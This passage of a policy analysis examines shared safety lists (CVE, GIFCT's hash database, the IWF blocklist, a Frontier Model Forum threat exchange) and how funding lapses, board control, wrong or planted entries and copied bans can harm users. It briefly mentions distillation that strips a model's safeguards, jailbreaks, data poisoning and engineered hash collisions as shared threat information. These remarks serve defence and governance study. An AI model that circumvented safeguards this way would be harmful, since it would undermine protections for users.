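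If the contract had lapsed, old records would have stayed available on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), MITRE said the programme's website would also stay up, but nobody would add new entries after April 16. Missing entries would have built up quickly, and they would build up faster now. IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* reports that the programme had published more than 67,000 entries in 2026 by mid-September, which is about 260 a day. At that rate, a copy of the old records would lack nearly 8,000 flaws after a month, and attackers tend to be interested in the newest ones.

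The National Vulnerability Database, which another US agency runs, adds severity scores and other details to CVE entries. It partly failed in early 2024, when its funding ran short and it stopped adding important details to many entries. CyberScoop's *Behind the struggle for control of the CVE program* reported in late 2025 that the agency still hadn't fully made up the shortfall. Subscribers could still download every entry, but without a score they might not know which flaws to fix first.

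#### A contract that the board can't read

The 11-month extension only postponed the CVE programme's funding deadline to March 2026. In January 2026, the programme's board learned that there would be no "funding cliff" in March. CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and the programme seems to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). It had previously competed with other projects for leftover money.

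The terms of MITRE's contract are secret, even from the CVE Board. One person close to the programme told CSO Online that it was "a mystery contract with a mystery number". At the board's January 21 meeting, a member again asked to see the contract, and MITRE's staff again said they couldn't provide it (CVE Board, 2026). MITRE cites legal protections around the agreement. According to board minutes, a member also filed a freedom-of-information request about MITRE's work and payment, but the government rejected it for lack of detail.

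The new arrangement is probably safer than the old one, but users can't judge how much safer because they don't know when the contract ends, whether CISA can cancel it early or what MITRE must hand over if it stops running the programme. Subscribers would need to know all three to plan for the next lapse.

A law could provide some of this certainty. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June on a plan to write the agency's role into the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning Congress that rigid rules could make the programme less adaptable (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A permanent legal role would make it harder to drop the programme through neglect, but it could also tie the programme more closely to one government, and the existing ties already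 worry some European users.

Experts disagree about how long it would take to replace MITRE. Pete Allor, a board member who helped to found a non-profit that hopes to take over, told CyberScoop that the move would be fairly easy because CVE is "just a namespace". Other experts want at least a year. Ben Edwards, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, thought that European organisations or a consortium would step in, because much of the programme's software and documentation is open. Several alternatives have appeared since the scare, but a second numbering system helps only if people can tell when two numbers refer to the same flaw.

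### When a member leaves

A shared list can lose a source of entries while its operator keeps running as normal. In 2025, X left GIFCT, which operates the terrorist-content hash database. X, then called Twitter, had been one of GIFCT's four founding companies.

A company that leaves has to find terrorist material without the database's updates, and the remaining members get no new hashes from a platform where such material often appears first. The hashes X already contributed probably stay in the database, but with no one at X to correct them.

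The damage depends on how much the departing member contributed. By early 2025, for example, Google had supplied NCMEC with hashes equal in number to roughly a fifth of NCMEC's list at the end of that year. If Google stopped contributing, subscribers' software would report no error, and subscribers might not notice for months that the list was growing more slowly.

### When legal protection lapses

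Members may also stop sharing because it has become legally risky. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share technical signs of a cyberattack, and gives them some protection from antitrust law. Congress let the Act expire on its scheduled date, September 30, 2025. It restored the protections about six weeks later, in November, but only to the end of January 2026. By January 21, CVE board members had heard of efforts to arrange another short extension.

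When a law like this expires, the servers keep running and companies can still send warnings to their competitors. But their lawyers may want to review each warning first, and a warning about an attack in progress loses much of its value in a day. The effect is hard to measure from outside because there is no public record of the warnings companies decided not to send.

AI developers have some stake in this. Some of the information that Frontier Model Forum members exchange, such as technical signs of an attempt to break into a company's systems, seems to be the kind the Act was meant to cover. Prompts that get a model to explain poisons fit much less well. The Forum's agreement sets rules for confidentiality and permitted use, but a private contract can't stop an outsider from suing.

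### When a government orders a model offline

The US export controls that took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 lasted 18 days. A moderation company that used Fable to check its clients' messages against their rules would have lost its model with almost no warning. All of its clients would have had to either let messages through unchecked or block them, starting at the same time. Some clients might not have known that the service depended on Fable. The controls had nothing to do with moderation, and neither the company nor its clients could have prevented them.

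A programmer may need only an hour or two to connect a different model, but that model can judge the same message differently. If the company had tuned its instructions and thresholds for Fable, it would need to test them again on the new model, preferably with messages that people had already labelled. A company that had done this testing in advance could have switched the same day to an older Claude model, which the order didn't cover.

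A second model from another American developer would protect against an order aimed at one company, but would help less if the government turned to several companies, as it did that June with GPT-5.6. A downloaded classifier would keep running. A government could still ban its use, but would have to enforce the ban against each company using it.

A sensible minimum for a safety service that runs on a hosted model is therefore a tested fallback that the same order would be unlikely to affect. A small downloaded classifier may be less accurate than Fable, but it only has to be better than accepting or rejecting everything for 18 days.

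### Notice, data and time to replace

| Case | Notice | What remained | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORDB's closure | None | Nothing that subscribers could query | Minutes, since other lists existed |
| Perspective API's closure | At least ten months | Scores for 5.9 million texts, but no model | Probably weeks for a website, longer for research |
| CVE, if the contract had lapsed | One day | All past records | Disputed, possibly more than a year |
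| Expiry of the 2015 Act | Almost ten years | Private agreements between companies | About six weeks, until Congress acted |
| Order against Fable and Mythos | Almost none | Customers' own prompts and records | Hours to connect another model, longer to test it |

The times for Perspective and Fable are rough estimates. They depend mostly on whether the subscriber has its own labelled examples to test a replacement with.

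More notice didn't reliably lead to better preparation. Congress had almost ten years to renew the 2015 Act and missed the deadline. ORDB's subscribers got no notice before the closure, but their queries then went unanswered for 15 months, which gave them time to remove the defunct list. Notice helps most when someone is responsible for acting on it, which is one reason to have software raise an alarm when a test entry fails.

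What a withdrawn service leaves behind is more useful if other people can add to it. A new operator could start from CVE's old records and open software, even if the handover took a year. Perspective's archived scores are valuable to researchers, but a newspaper can't use them to moderate new comments. It would need the model, which Jigsaw has not released.

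## Who controls the entries and the membership, and how control can be captured

A shared list can run without faults while someone uses it for a purpose its subscribers never agreed to. The risk of this depends on who can admit members, define what the list may contain, add or remove entries, and decide how members may use the data.

### The four powers

Control over admission matters most when members compete. A founder with a vote on applications could keep out a rival, which would then have to find harmful material without the list. A company that supplies a large share of the entries might be able to do this without a vote, by threatening to stop contributing if the rival joined. A funder could make a grant conditional on the rival's exclusion, and a government could press the operator to turn away a foreign company. Outsiders can usually see who belongs but not who was rejected. A rejected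 company may also keep quiet, because news of the rejection could make its platform look unsafe.

Whoever writes the definitions can affect thousands of entries by changing one sentence. A government might want the definition of terrorism to cover a separatist movement it is fighting. A founder or large contributor might support strict rules for a feature that only its competitors offer, and a funder might pay for work on one kind of extremism but not another. If the operator publishes its rules, outsiders can see the new wording, though probably not who asked for it.

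Control over individual entries is easier to abuse unnoticed than control over membership. A security ministry could persuade an employee of a large contributor to add an opposition video to a terrorism list. Other members would see only a hash and a label, as they do for any other entry. The person who posted the video would be told that a platform removed it for breaking the platform's own rules. Deleting a correct entry attracts even less attention, because nobody's post disappears. A founder or funder embarrassed by an entry could ask for its deletion as a favour.

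Members can also misuse the data after they receive it. A company could use reports of a competitor's weaknesses to win customers, and a government with access to a misuse registry could search it for journalists. A funder might obtain the data for research and then build a product with it. This would happen inside the recipient's systems, so outsiders would probably learn of it only from a leak, a lawsuit or an audit.

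Control over membership can bring some control over the entries. For example, a board that admits only companies with similar views of extremism has largely decided what the list will contain.

### GIFCT's board

Both GIFCT, which runs the terrorist-content database, and its members can add hashes, and each member decides what to do about a match. But applications for membership go through a board on which the founding companies hold most of the seats.

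According to GIFCT's *Governance*, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have seats as founders, and the members elect up to two more companies each year. Discord and Twitch won those seats for 2026, and Meta is chair that year. If decisions need only a simple majority, the three founders can outvote the two elected companies whenever all three agree. Only the elected companies have to win their seats again each year.

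The elected seats are an improvement, but a slow one. GIFCT says they reflect the recommendations of a 2021 assessment of its impact on human rights, but members did not hold the election until 2025.

The board also has some power over what goes into the database. When an attacker films a killing, GIFCT can open a special procedure that lets members add hashes of the footage under a label for that attack. Under rules introduced in September 2025, this requires a formal decision by the board. In 2025, GIFCT and its members shared information about 113 violent incidents. GIFCT activated its incident procedures 14 times, and two of those activations allowed members to share hashes of the attacker's footage.

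Many of the other attackers may have left no footage to share. But if the board were slow to act on attacks by one movement or in one region, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the board was reluctant or had no footage to share.

### TikTok's failed application

TikTok's 2023 application to join GIFCT failed because two of the four board members abstained, according to a WIRED investigation. The founding companies held all four seats at the time, and two of them, Meta and YouTube, ran short-video services that competed with TikTok.

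An abstention is hard to interpret. A company might abstain to deny a competitor the benefits of membership, because it has a conflict of interest and thinks it shouldn't decide, or because it has doubts about the applicant. American politicians were trying to restrict TikTok at the time because of its Chinese owner, which could have made any American company cautious.

The effect was the same whatever the reason, since the two remaining votes weren't enough to admit TikTok. This is a flaw in the board's design. Directors with a conflict of interest normally stay out of a vote, but on a small board of competitors, staying out can amount to voting no. Such a board needs people who can vote in place of the conflicted directors.

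GIFCT's published criteria leave room for judgment too. An applicant must:

- prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity in its public policies
- act on users' reports and hear their appeals
- be willing to explore new technical tools
- publish regular transparency reports
- commit publicly to the UN's principles on business and human rights
- support civil society groups that challenge extremism

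GIFCT has six criteria for membership. Anyone can check whether a company publishes a transparency report, but whether it supports civil society enough is a matter of opinion. A company that meets all six criteria still needs confirmation from GIFCT, its members and the board.

TikTok joined in 2025, in a record group of seven that included Anthropic, Roblox and Snap. Its admission makes a lasting plan to exclude it unlikely, but doesn't explain the first vote. For about two years, TikTok went without the database, and other members got no hashes from one of the world's largest video platforms. The gap may have lasted longer, because GIFCT did not name TikTok among the companies using the database or connecting to it at the end of 2025.

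GIFCT also brought its advice for applicants in-house that year. Staff now tell a company which criteria it doesn't meet and help it meet them, free of charge. Three platforms produced their first transparency reports as a result. An applicant with a written record of meeting every criterion would at least be better placed to ask why the board had turned it down.

### GIFCT's advisory committee

Outsiders advise GIFCT through an Independent Advisory Committee. Most of its members must come from civil society, which GIFCT defines broadly enough to include researchers and foundations. A minority represent governments and intergovernmental bodies, currently including Canada, France, Germany, Australia, the EU and the UN's counter-terrorism directorate. A government can take part only if it belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have pledged to protect human rights online.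 Government representatives can't chair the committee.

These rules should make it hard for an authoritarian government to influence GIFCT through the committee, but they do less to restrain the founding companies. The committee meets alongside the board and writes an annual report, but it can only advise. The board also reviews and updates the committee's membership, so the companies have a say in who scrutinises them.

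### Sharing information about model copying

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is a harder case, because its members may have both safety and commercial reasons to share the same information. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about *adversarial distillation*, which means training a model on another company's answers without permission. The report relied on people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

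The security argument is that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, gives coding as an example. A model trained on code written by another model may become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws but learn little about when to refuse. Most Chinese developers also let anyone download their models, so they couldn't add the missing safeguards to every copy later.

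The commercial interest is just as clear, because Chinese models are often cheaper and a good copy could take customers from the company that paid to develop the original. One person who described the findings to reporters said US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year. By April, the three companies had not shown how much of China's progress depended on copying. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry later denied similar accusations from the US government and said that Americans had "extensively distilled Chinese models".

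A company can sincerely care about both safety and competition, but the two lead to different priorities. Members concerned mainly with safety would concentrate on people who copy dangerous abilities, such as writing exploits, while members concerned mainly with competition would care just as much about someone copying a model's skill at writing advertisements. The Forum's brief lists four common targets: mathematical or scientific reasoning, coding and tool use, work with images, and general reasoning. It gives a safety reason for each, but general reasoning covers almost anything a customer would pay for.

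Innocent users could also suffer. Someone trying to copy a model might ask it to solve science problems step by step, criticise a chain of reasoning, or grade another model's answers and explain the grades. The Forum acknowledges that all these methods have harmless uses, which makes copying hard to detect. A university team that uses Claude to grade 50,000 answers for a study could look a lot like it was copying the model. If Anthropic flagged the team, and OpenAI and Google acted on the flag without checking, the team would lose access to all three companies' models. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

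### Within the agreement or beyond it?

The text of the Forum's information-sharing agreement isn't public, but the Forum's descriptions of it give some support for thinking it covers model copying. The agreement's threat category includes attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and people who copy models often access them covertly and break the developer's terms of use. Some try to extract the detailed reasoning that a company hides from users, which looks fairly similar to getting around a safeguard.

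But the Frontier Model Forum says the agreement targets the most serious and distinctive risks of frontier AI. A company that subscribes to a model and uses its answers to train a cheap translation model has probably broken a contract, but it hasn't endangered the public. The Forum's examples in May 2026, a month after the news reports, included jailbreaks and data poisoning but not distillation. The companies may therefore be sharing information about distillation through the Forum under some other arrangement.

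Each company writes its own terms of use, so if breaking them counts as unauthorised access, a company can create new "threats" by adding a clause. For example, it could forbid customers from publishing comparisons between its models and competitors' models, and then report those who did.

On the public evidence, sharing ways to detect large copying campaigns seems to fit the agreement's wording but stretches its purpose. The limits on use therefore matter more than the category of information. Members may use what they receive only to make AI safer and more secure. Blocking a campaign that extracts hacking skills clearly meets that condition, but using the same warning to keep a low-cost competitor out of the market would not. The Forum hasn't explained how it checks what members do with the information.

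### The antitrust question

Antitrust law could provide such a check from outside, but companies are unsure what it allows. The people who described the exchange in April said this uncertainty was limiting what members shared about copying. The US government withdrew its 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, without a replacement, shortly before President Trump took office in 2025. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, has asked for new guidance that covers AI safety. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026, according to ProMarket.

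In a 2014 statement, the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They contrasted this with sharing information about prices, output, costs or customers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from October 2026, describes the statement as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities.

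Sharing a jailbreak would carry less legal risk for AI companies than sharing a list of accounts suspected of copying. The wording of a prompt reveals little about a company's business, but the accounts belong to customers. If competitors agreed not to serve those customers, a court might treat the agreement as a boycott.

Officials doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect large companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited developers with specific concerns to a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

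Kanter may well be right about the law, and courts can take the agencies' guidance into account, but neither prevents private lawsuits. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes one that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. The suit isn't about sharing information about threats, but it gives the companies' lawyers another reason to be careful. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, had warned in March 2026 that the mere perception of antitrust risk could deter cautious companies from cooperating on safety.

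Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have proposed a narrower solution than an antitrust exemption. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) would give an *affirmative defence* to developers that collaborate in good faith and "exclusively to address a covered AI-security risk". Someone could still sue a developer, but the developer would win if it proved that it met these conditions. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support the bill as a way to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work.

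The word "exclusively" could cause trouble in model-copying cases. A company that blocks a copier protects both the public and its own sales, so a court might have to decide whether the commercial benefit rules out the defence. Still, a defence with conditions seems safer than a broad exemption. Courts can force companies to hand over internal messages, a power that GIFCT's advisory committee, for example, lacks. A broad exemption would remove that threat and make it easier for members to misuse shared data undetected.

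### The content cartel argument

In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar Douek raised a broader objection to this kind of cooperation, before AI developers had an exchange of their own. Douek defines content cartels as arrangements in which platforms work together to remove content or people from their services without adequate oversight. Douek argues that several companies acting together, even if they compete fiercely in every other way, can be just as unaccountable as one dominant company that decides what everyone may say online.

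According to the same argument, such arrangements start when companies and governments identify a serious harm that they could tackle better together. Critics warn about censorship, but the harm seems bad enough to justify an exception, as long as the scope stays narrow. Supporters of the next shared system cite the first as a success. The databases of child abuse images became the model for GIFCT's database, and a US Senate committee cited NCMEC when it called for more cooperation against foreign influence campaigns. Others proposed similar arrangements for deepfakes and hate speech, where people agree much less about what is harmful.

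Some of Douek's evidence consists only of proposals, such as one for a deepfake database. But GIFCT did expand what its members could add after 2020. The news reports on model copying partly fit the pattern too, since they describe an exchange set up for severe safety risks that now also handles a commercial dispute. Expansion isn't always a step towards abuse, though. GIFCT's early rules left out most far-right propaganda, a serious gap that would have remained under the original scope.

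Douek doesn't want platforms to stop cooperating, because influence campaigns operate on many of them at once. Observers credited GIFCT with preventing footage of a 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, from going viral. Competition alone wouldn't solve such problems and could make some worse, so Douek calls for independent oversight.

#### Do independent decisions solve the problem?

GIFCT's answer is that its members share information but not decisions, since each company applies its own rules to a match.

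This is a good reply when people review the matches. Suppose a news video gets into the database by mistake and users post it on ten platforms. If each platform has a reviewer who spots such mistakes 80% of the time, an average of two platforms will wrongly remove the video. If the platforms remove matches automatically, all ten will remove it. In practice, the reviewers would probably do somewhat worse than 80%, because a "terrorist content" label could influence their judgment and the same ambiguous clip could mislead several of them.

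The reply that each platform makes its own decisions is weaker on accountability. A user who successfully appeals a video's removal on one platform gets it back there, but the entry stays in the database unless its contributor removes it. The user may have to appeal to each of the other platforms without learning that they all relied on the same entry. Independent decisions also don't help a company that the board has refused to admit.

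### How governments influence lists

Governments can't search GIFCT's database, but they strongly influenced what it contained. When its rules covered only groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, diplomats in effect decided which groups qualified. The UN list had an advantage over private judgments because anyone could read it and object to what it left out. GIFCT no longer follows any single government's list, which gives its members more freedom to cover other movements but also gives more power to whoever writes the criteria.

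Funders can also influence a list. The US government pays for the CVE catalogue of software flaws and supports NCMEC's CyberTipline. An official who controls a contract could hint that renewal depends on dropping an awkward entry, and the operator might comply without anyone putting the request in writing. However, the alarm over CVE in 2025 was about whether the catalogue would continue, not about government interference with its entries.

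Informal pressure is the best documented of the three. Douek describes how technology executives resisted a shared terrorism database in early 2016. One feared that governments "would all come knocking" once they heard about it. But after terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels, EU legislators threatened new laws if companies didn't take "voluntary" action. The companies announced the database by the end of the year, and Douek traces GIFCT's creation directly to this pressure.

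US agencies have also encouraged cooperation. In 2019, law enforcement officials met Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter to discuss election interference, and few details became public. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI publicly urged AI companies to share information about Chinese distillation campaigns. An appeal like this is easier to scrutinise than a private meeting because critics can read it and China can reply.

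The most troubling influence would be a request about one particular file. Suppose an official tells a member company about a video, and the company decides that it qualifies and adds its hash. This may be a good use of the official's knowledge, but it may also be how an opposition video gets onto the list. Unless someone records where the tip came from, the entry looks the same in both cases, and the same as one the company found itself.

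### Opportunity and proof

Proving capture requires showing that a party used its control against the agreed purpose. None of the cases above meets that standard. Two board members' abstentions kept TikTok out, but their reasons aren't known. The companies that reportedly share information about copying have a commercial interest in doing so, but there is no public evidence that they misused what they received. EU legislators pushed companies to build a database, which is different from choosing its entries. The UN list made the database one-sided, but following that list was the agreed purpose at the time.

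The lack of a proven case of capture is weak reassurance when outsiders can see so little. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has captured a list, and that outsiders would discover only one capture in ten. If nobody finds anything, the observer's estimate should fall only to about 18%. If auditors could detect nine captures in ten, finding nothing would lower it to about 2%.

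## Mistaken, planted and leaked entries

One wrong entry in a shared list can harm people even when nobody has captured the list and every server is working. In December 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) added two web addresses to a list that internet providers used for blocking. Over the next four days, many people in Britain could not edit Wikipedia.

### How two addresses locked out Wikipedia's editors

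The case began when a member of the public reported the cover of *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German band Scorpions. The original sleeve shows a naked girl, and the IWF judged the picture "potentially illegal" under UK law. The IWF then added two Wikipedia pages to its list, one about the album and one about the copyright status of the scanned cover (Light Blue Touchpaper, *Technical aspects of the censoring of Wikipedia*, 2008). It sent the list to most British providers twice a day. The IWF claimed that 95% of residential providers used the list (The Signpost, *Wikipedia blocked over concerns of child pornography*, 2009).

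To block two pages without blocking the whole site, providers sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few intermediary computers, which compared each request with the list. Many people then reached Wikipedia from the same few internet addresses. Wikipedia's volunteers stop vandals by blocking their addresses, so blocking one vandal now stopped every customer of the same provider from editing without an account. Those customers couldn't open an account either, because Wikipedia didn't accept registrations from blocked addresses. The Register's *IWF pulls Wikipedia from child porn blacklist* (2008) names six providers that routed traffic this way.

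The same entry had different effects at different providers. The IWF had written the album page's address without capital letters, a form that Wikipedia redirects to another address. Providers whose software was case-sensitive therefore let people read the article, while others blocked it. BT, one of the largest providers, seems not to have applied the block until Monday. Some customers saw a notice about the block, but others got a blank page or a fake "not found" error, and many help desks didn't know their company blocked anything.

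Wikipedia's volunteers identified both addresses in just over three hours, largely because the same picture had caused a row in the United States that May. Light Blue Touchpaper estimates that a block might normally go unnoticed for days or weeks. A small website without volunteers to compare reports might have mistaken the block for a server fault.

### Correcting an entry

After Wikipedia complained, the IWF's appeals procedure confirmed that the image was potentially illegal (statement quoted in MarkJ (2008), *Internet Watch Foundation U-Turns on Wikipedia Block*). The IWF's board removed the page from the list anyway, because the image had been around for decades and was widely available. The board also regretted the effects on Wikipedia's users and admitted that the IWF's efforts to make such images harder to find had "the opposite effect".

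The IWF never accepted that it had misjudged the picture, and Out-Law News' *Why the IWF was wrong to lift its ban* argued that the real mistake was removing the entry. The technical errors are easier to agree on. The IWF listed two pages of text but not the addresses of the image files, which made even a careful legal judgement about the image much less useful. It also got the capitals wrong and apparently didn't foresee what a block would do to one of the most popular websites in Britain.

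GIFCT removed two hashes of the harmless music video from its terrorist-content database with much less publicity. The contributor had reviewed the video again and found nothing violent, graphic or explicit. GIFCT reported that the year's removals, including these two, reduced the total number of hashes even though the number of distinct items grew.

GIFCT didn't name the song. According to the newsletter The Final Boss, a hash in the database wrongly flagged thousands of copies of a Rick Astley video. This is probably the same case, but the newsletter cites no source. In its account, GIFCT didn't say how many copies matched, how long the hashes had been in the database or whether any platform deleted a video because of them. The error was discovered only because a second company recorded its disagreement, and just 2% of hashes have a recorded second opinion. GIFCT has since worked with START,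 an American terrorism research centre, on recommendations for making the database more accurate, and planned to carry them out during 2025 (GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*).

Removing an entry also doesn't undo what subscribers have already done with it. Each platform that had acted on a wrong GIFCT hash would still have to find and restore the videos it had deleted and clear the records of the people who had posted them. An operator could help by telling subscribers that an entry was wrong instead of only dropping it from the next update. This matters even more for a misuse registry, since the subscriber may have closed someone's account months earlier.

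### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people if very few users are malicious. In a hypothetical example, a provider has 1 million accounts, 100 of them malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

- Correct flags: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- Wrong flags: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of flagged accounts that are malicious: 90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

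The detector correctly clears 99.9% of legitimate users, but only 8% of the accounts it flags are malicious. Catching all 100 malicious accounts would raise that share only to 9%, while reducing the proportion of legitimate users it wrongly flags from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

Human review can help just as much. If reviewers clear 95% of the innocent users and uphold 95% of the correct flags, about 50 wrong bans and 86 right ones remain, so 63% of the banned accounts are malicious. This assumes the reviewers can see what the users did.

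Suppose the same million people each have an account with five providers. The providers have equally good detectors, make their mistakes independently and ban everyone they flag. If each provider acts only on its own flags, about 5,000 legitimate users lose at least one account, but the chance that a given legitimate user loses all five is 0.001⁵, or one in a quadrillion. If the providers automatically copy each other's bans, those roughly 5,000 users each lose all five accounts.

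| Rule | Malicious users banned by all five | Legitimate users banned by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider acts on its own flags | 59 | Practically none |
| One provider's flag leads to a ban at all five | 100 | 5,000 |
| Two providers' flags lead to a ban at all five | 100 | 10 |

Copying removes the 41 malicious users who would otherwise have kept at least one account, which is what its supporters want. But 98% of the people it shuts out everywhere are legitimate users, and legitimate users lose about 25,000 accounts in total, compared with 5,000 without copying.

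Waiting for a second provider's flag would do worse in practice than its almost ideal result in the table. Providers that use the same classifier would make many of the same mistakes, as with shared refusal rules. Some users also look suspicious to every provider. Scripps News reported that, in 30 days of activity, Anthropic found about 35 biology research efforts that raised possible concerns, but the company couldn't be certain whether the people involved meant harm. The people in Anthropic's published case studies were working scientists. A virologist who worries one company's reviewers will probably worry another's, so a third company may learn little more from two flags than from one.

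The two-flag rule also fails when a malicious user has so far misused only one service, which is when other providers would most want a warning. After the first flag, they could review the user's activity on their own services and ban the user only if they find misuse. This takes staff time, but a flag with 8% accuracy doesn't justify much more than a review.

### What ban and appeal figures can show

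Real error rates are hard to find. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The table adds figures for the preceding year from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the 2025 edition of *System Trust and Reporting*. Its figures for the first half of 2026 come from an edition published in July.

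| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The share of bans in late 2025 that were wrong may have been higher than 0.12% (1,700 out of 1.45 million), because fewer than 4% of the banned accounts led to an appeal. Some people who didn't appeal surely knew they had broken the rules, but others may not have known they could appeal, may not have thought it would work or may have opened an account elsewhere.

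If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that Anthropic reviewed, about 47,000 bans (3.3%) would have been wrong. That is probably too high, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost 30, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which is closer to the true rate.

The appeal decisions are also an imperfect standard. Anthropic judges appeals against its own bans, so it may uphold some mistaken ones. It may also lift a ban on someone who did break a rule. Readers can't match the ban and appeal totals exactly, because the company may decide an appeal in a later period than the ban.

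Many of the bans may also have nothing to do with dangerous misuse. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location and breaking the terms of service as grounds for a ban. A reversal might only correct a mistake about someone's location. Anthropic doesn't explain the changes in its figures. The jump to 11.4 million bans could reflect a wave of mass-produced accounts, stricter detection or something else, and the higher share of successful appeals could mean more mistakes or a more generous review.

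A better measure would be to give reviewers the evidence from a random sample of bans, appealed or not, without telling them the original decision. With separate results for weapons, fraud and location rules, other developers could see which kinds of ban to rely on.

Copied bans would make appeals harder. Anthropic's appeal form works only for someone logged in to the banned account. A person who lost accounts at four other companies because of Anthropic's entry might have to appeal to all five, and might not know which company made the original entry. Courthouse News reports that independent bodies in the EU hear some disputes with social networks. But an outside ruling against one company would help only if the other four also acted on it.

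### Planted entries and engineered matches

Some wrong entries are deliberate. Someone could report a rival or a journalist for misuse that never happened, and a contributor could add an entry to settle a score. Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, mention email blocklist operators who made "spite listings" of people who had insulted them, and see nothing inherently wrong with this if the operator discloses it. That is reasonable for email, where they counted more than 700 public lists and an administrator could easily drop a spiteful one, but it would be a bad rule for a registry that every large AI company used.

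Planting is also hard to prove. In 2022 a group of adult performers sued Meta and the companies behind the subscription site OnlyFans, alleging that Meta had falsely labelled performers as terrorists to hurt OnlyFans' competitors and that the labels had then entered an industry hash database. A federal judge ruled for Meta in September 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Beats Lawsuit Claiming it Blacklisted OnlyFans Competitors* (2024). The performers had "failed to find any proof", but the judge criticised Meta's "questionable recordkeeping" for its list of dangerous organisations and individuals (*Class Action Alleges Meta, OnlyFans ‘Blacklisted’ Certain Adult Performers*).

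The ruling doesn't support the claim that anyone planted entries. But the case took more than two and a half years, and a record of each entry's *provenance* (who added it, when and on what evidence) could have helped to settle it sooner. Lewis and Sergeant recommend keeping this record for every listing and making it public, except for details that would help spammers. A misuse registry would have to keep more of it private, but an auditor could still see it. When an entry turns out to be false, provenance lets the operator find everything else that came from the same source, though it doesn't prevent the first false entry.

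Corroboration makes it harder to plant a false entry, provided that the operator counts independent evidence rather than complaints. Fifty reports from accounts controlled by one person should count as one. If four providers ban someone because a fifth did, their bans add no new evidence. An operator that ranked entries by the number of companies acting on them would wrongly treat those copied bans as confirmation.

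A false match can occur even when every entry in a list is correct. Perceptual hash matching tolerates small differences, so someone can construct a harmless image whose hash is close to a listed one. If an innocent person then uploads the image, the software reports a match. *Perceptual hashing technology*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, lists false matches and the need to trust a database's integrity among the method's limitations.

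Engineered hash matches could have serious consequences at an AI company. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching. A second, different hashing algorithm would catch many engineered matches, because an image built to trigger a false match in one algorithm will usually not trigger one in the other. A person who looks at the image before the company bans or reports anyone should catch most of the rest.

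Human review is weaker for copied bans, since the second company usually can't see the conversation that led to the original ban. Its reviewer may have only an account identifier and the words "biological misuse". Lewis and Sergeant insist that a mail administrator who uses someone else's list remains responsible for what the filter blocks. Applied to AI, this principle would mean a company shouldn't close an account on evidence it has never seen.

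Expiry dates limit the damage from errors that all these checks miss. Lewis and Sergeant advise operators to let listings expire unless the reasons for them still hold, and report that some automated lists become less accurate as time passes since their last detection. The right period depends on the entry. A flag on an account might lapse after 90 days without new evidence, while the hash of a correctly identified child abuse image has no reason to lapse. A short period also lets patient attackers return, so a registry might keep descriptions of their methods longer than it keeps their identities.

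People need a way to get an entry removed before it expires. Lewis and Sergeant call for a private channel for removal requests and a reply within two days. They also forbid operators to use the list in a way that blocks these requests, which can easily happen when someone emails a request from a listed address.

### The registry as a target

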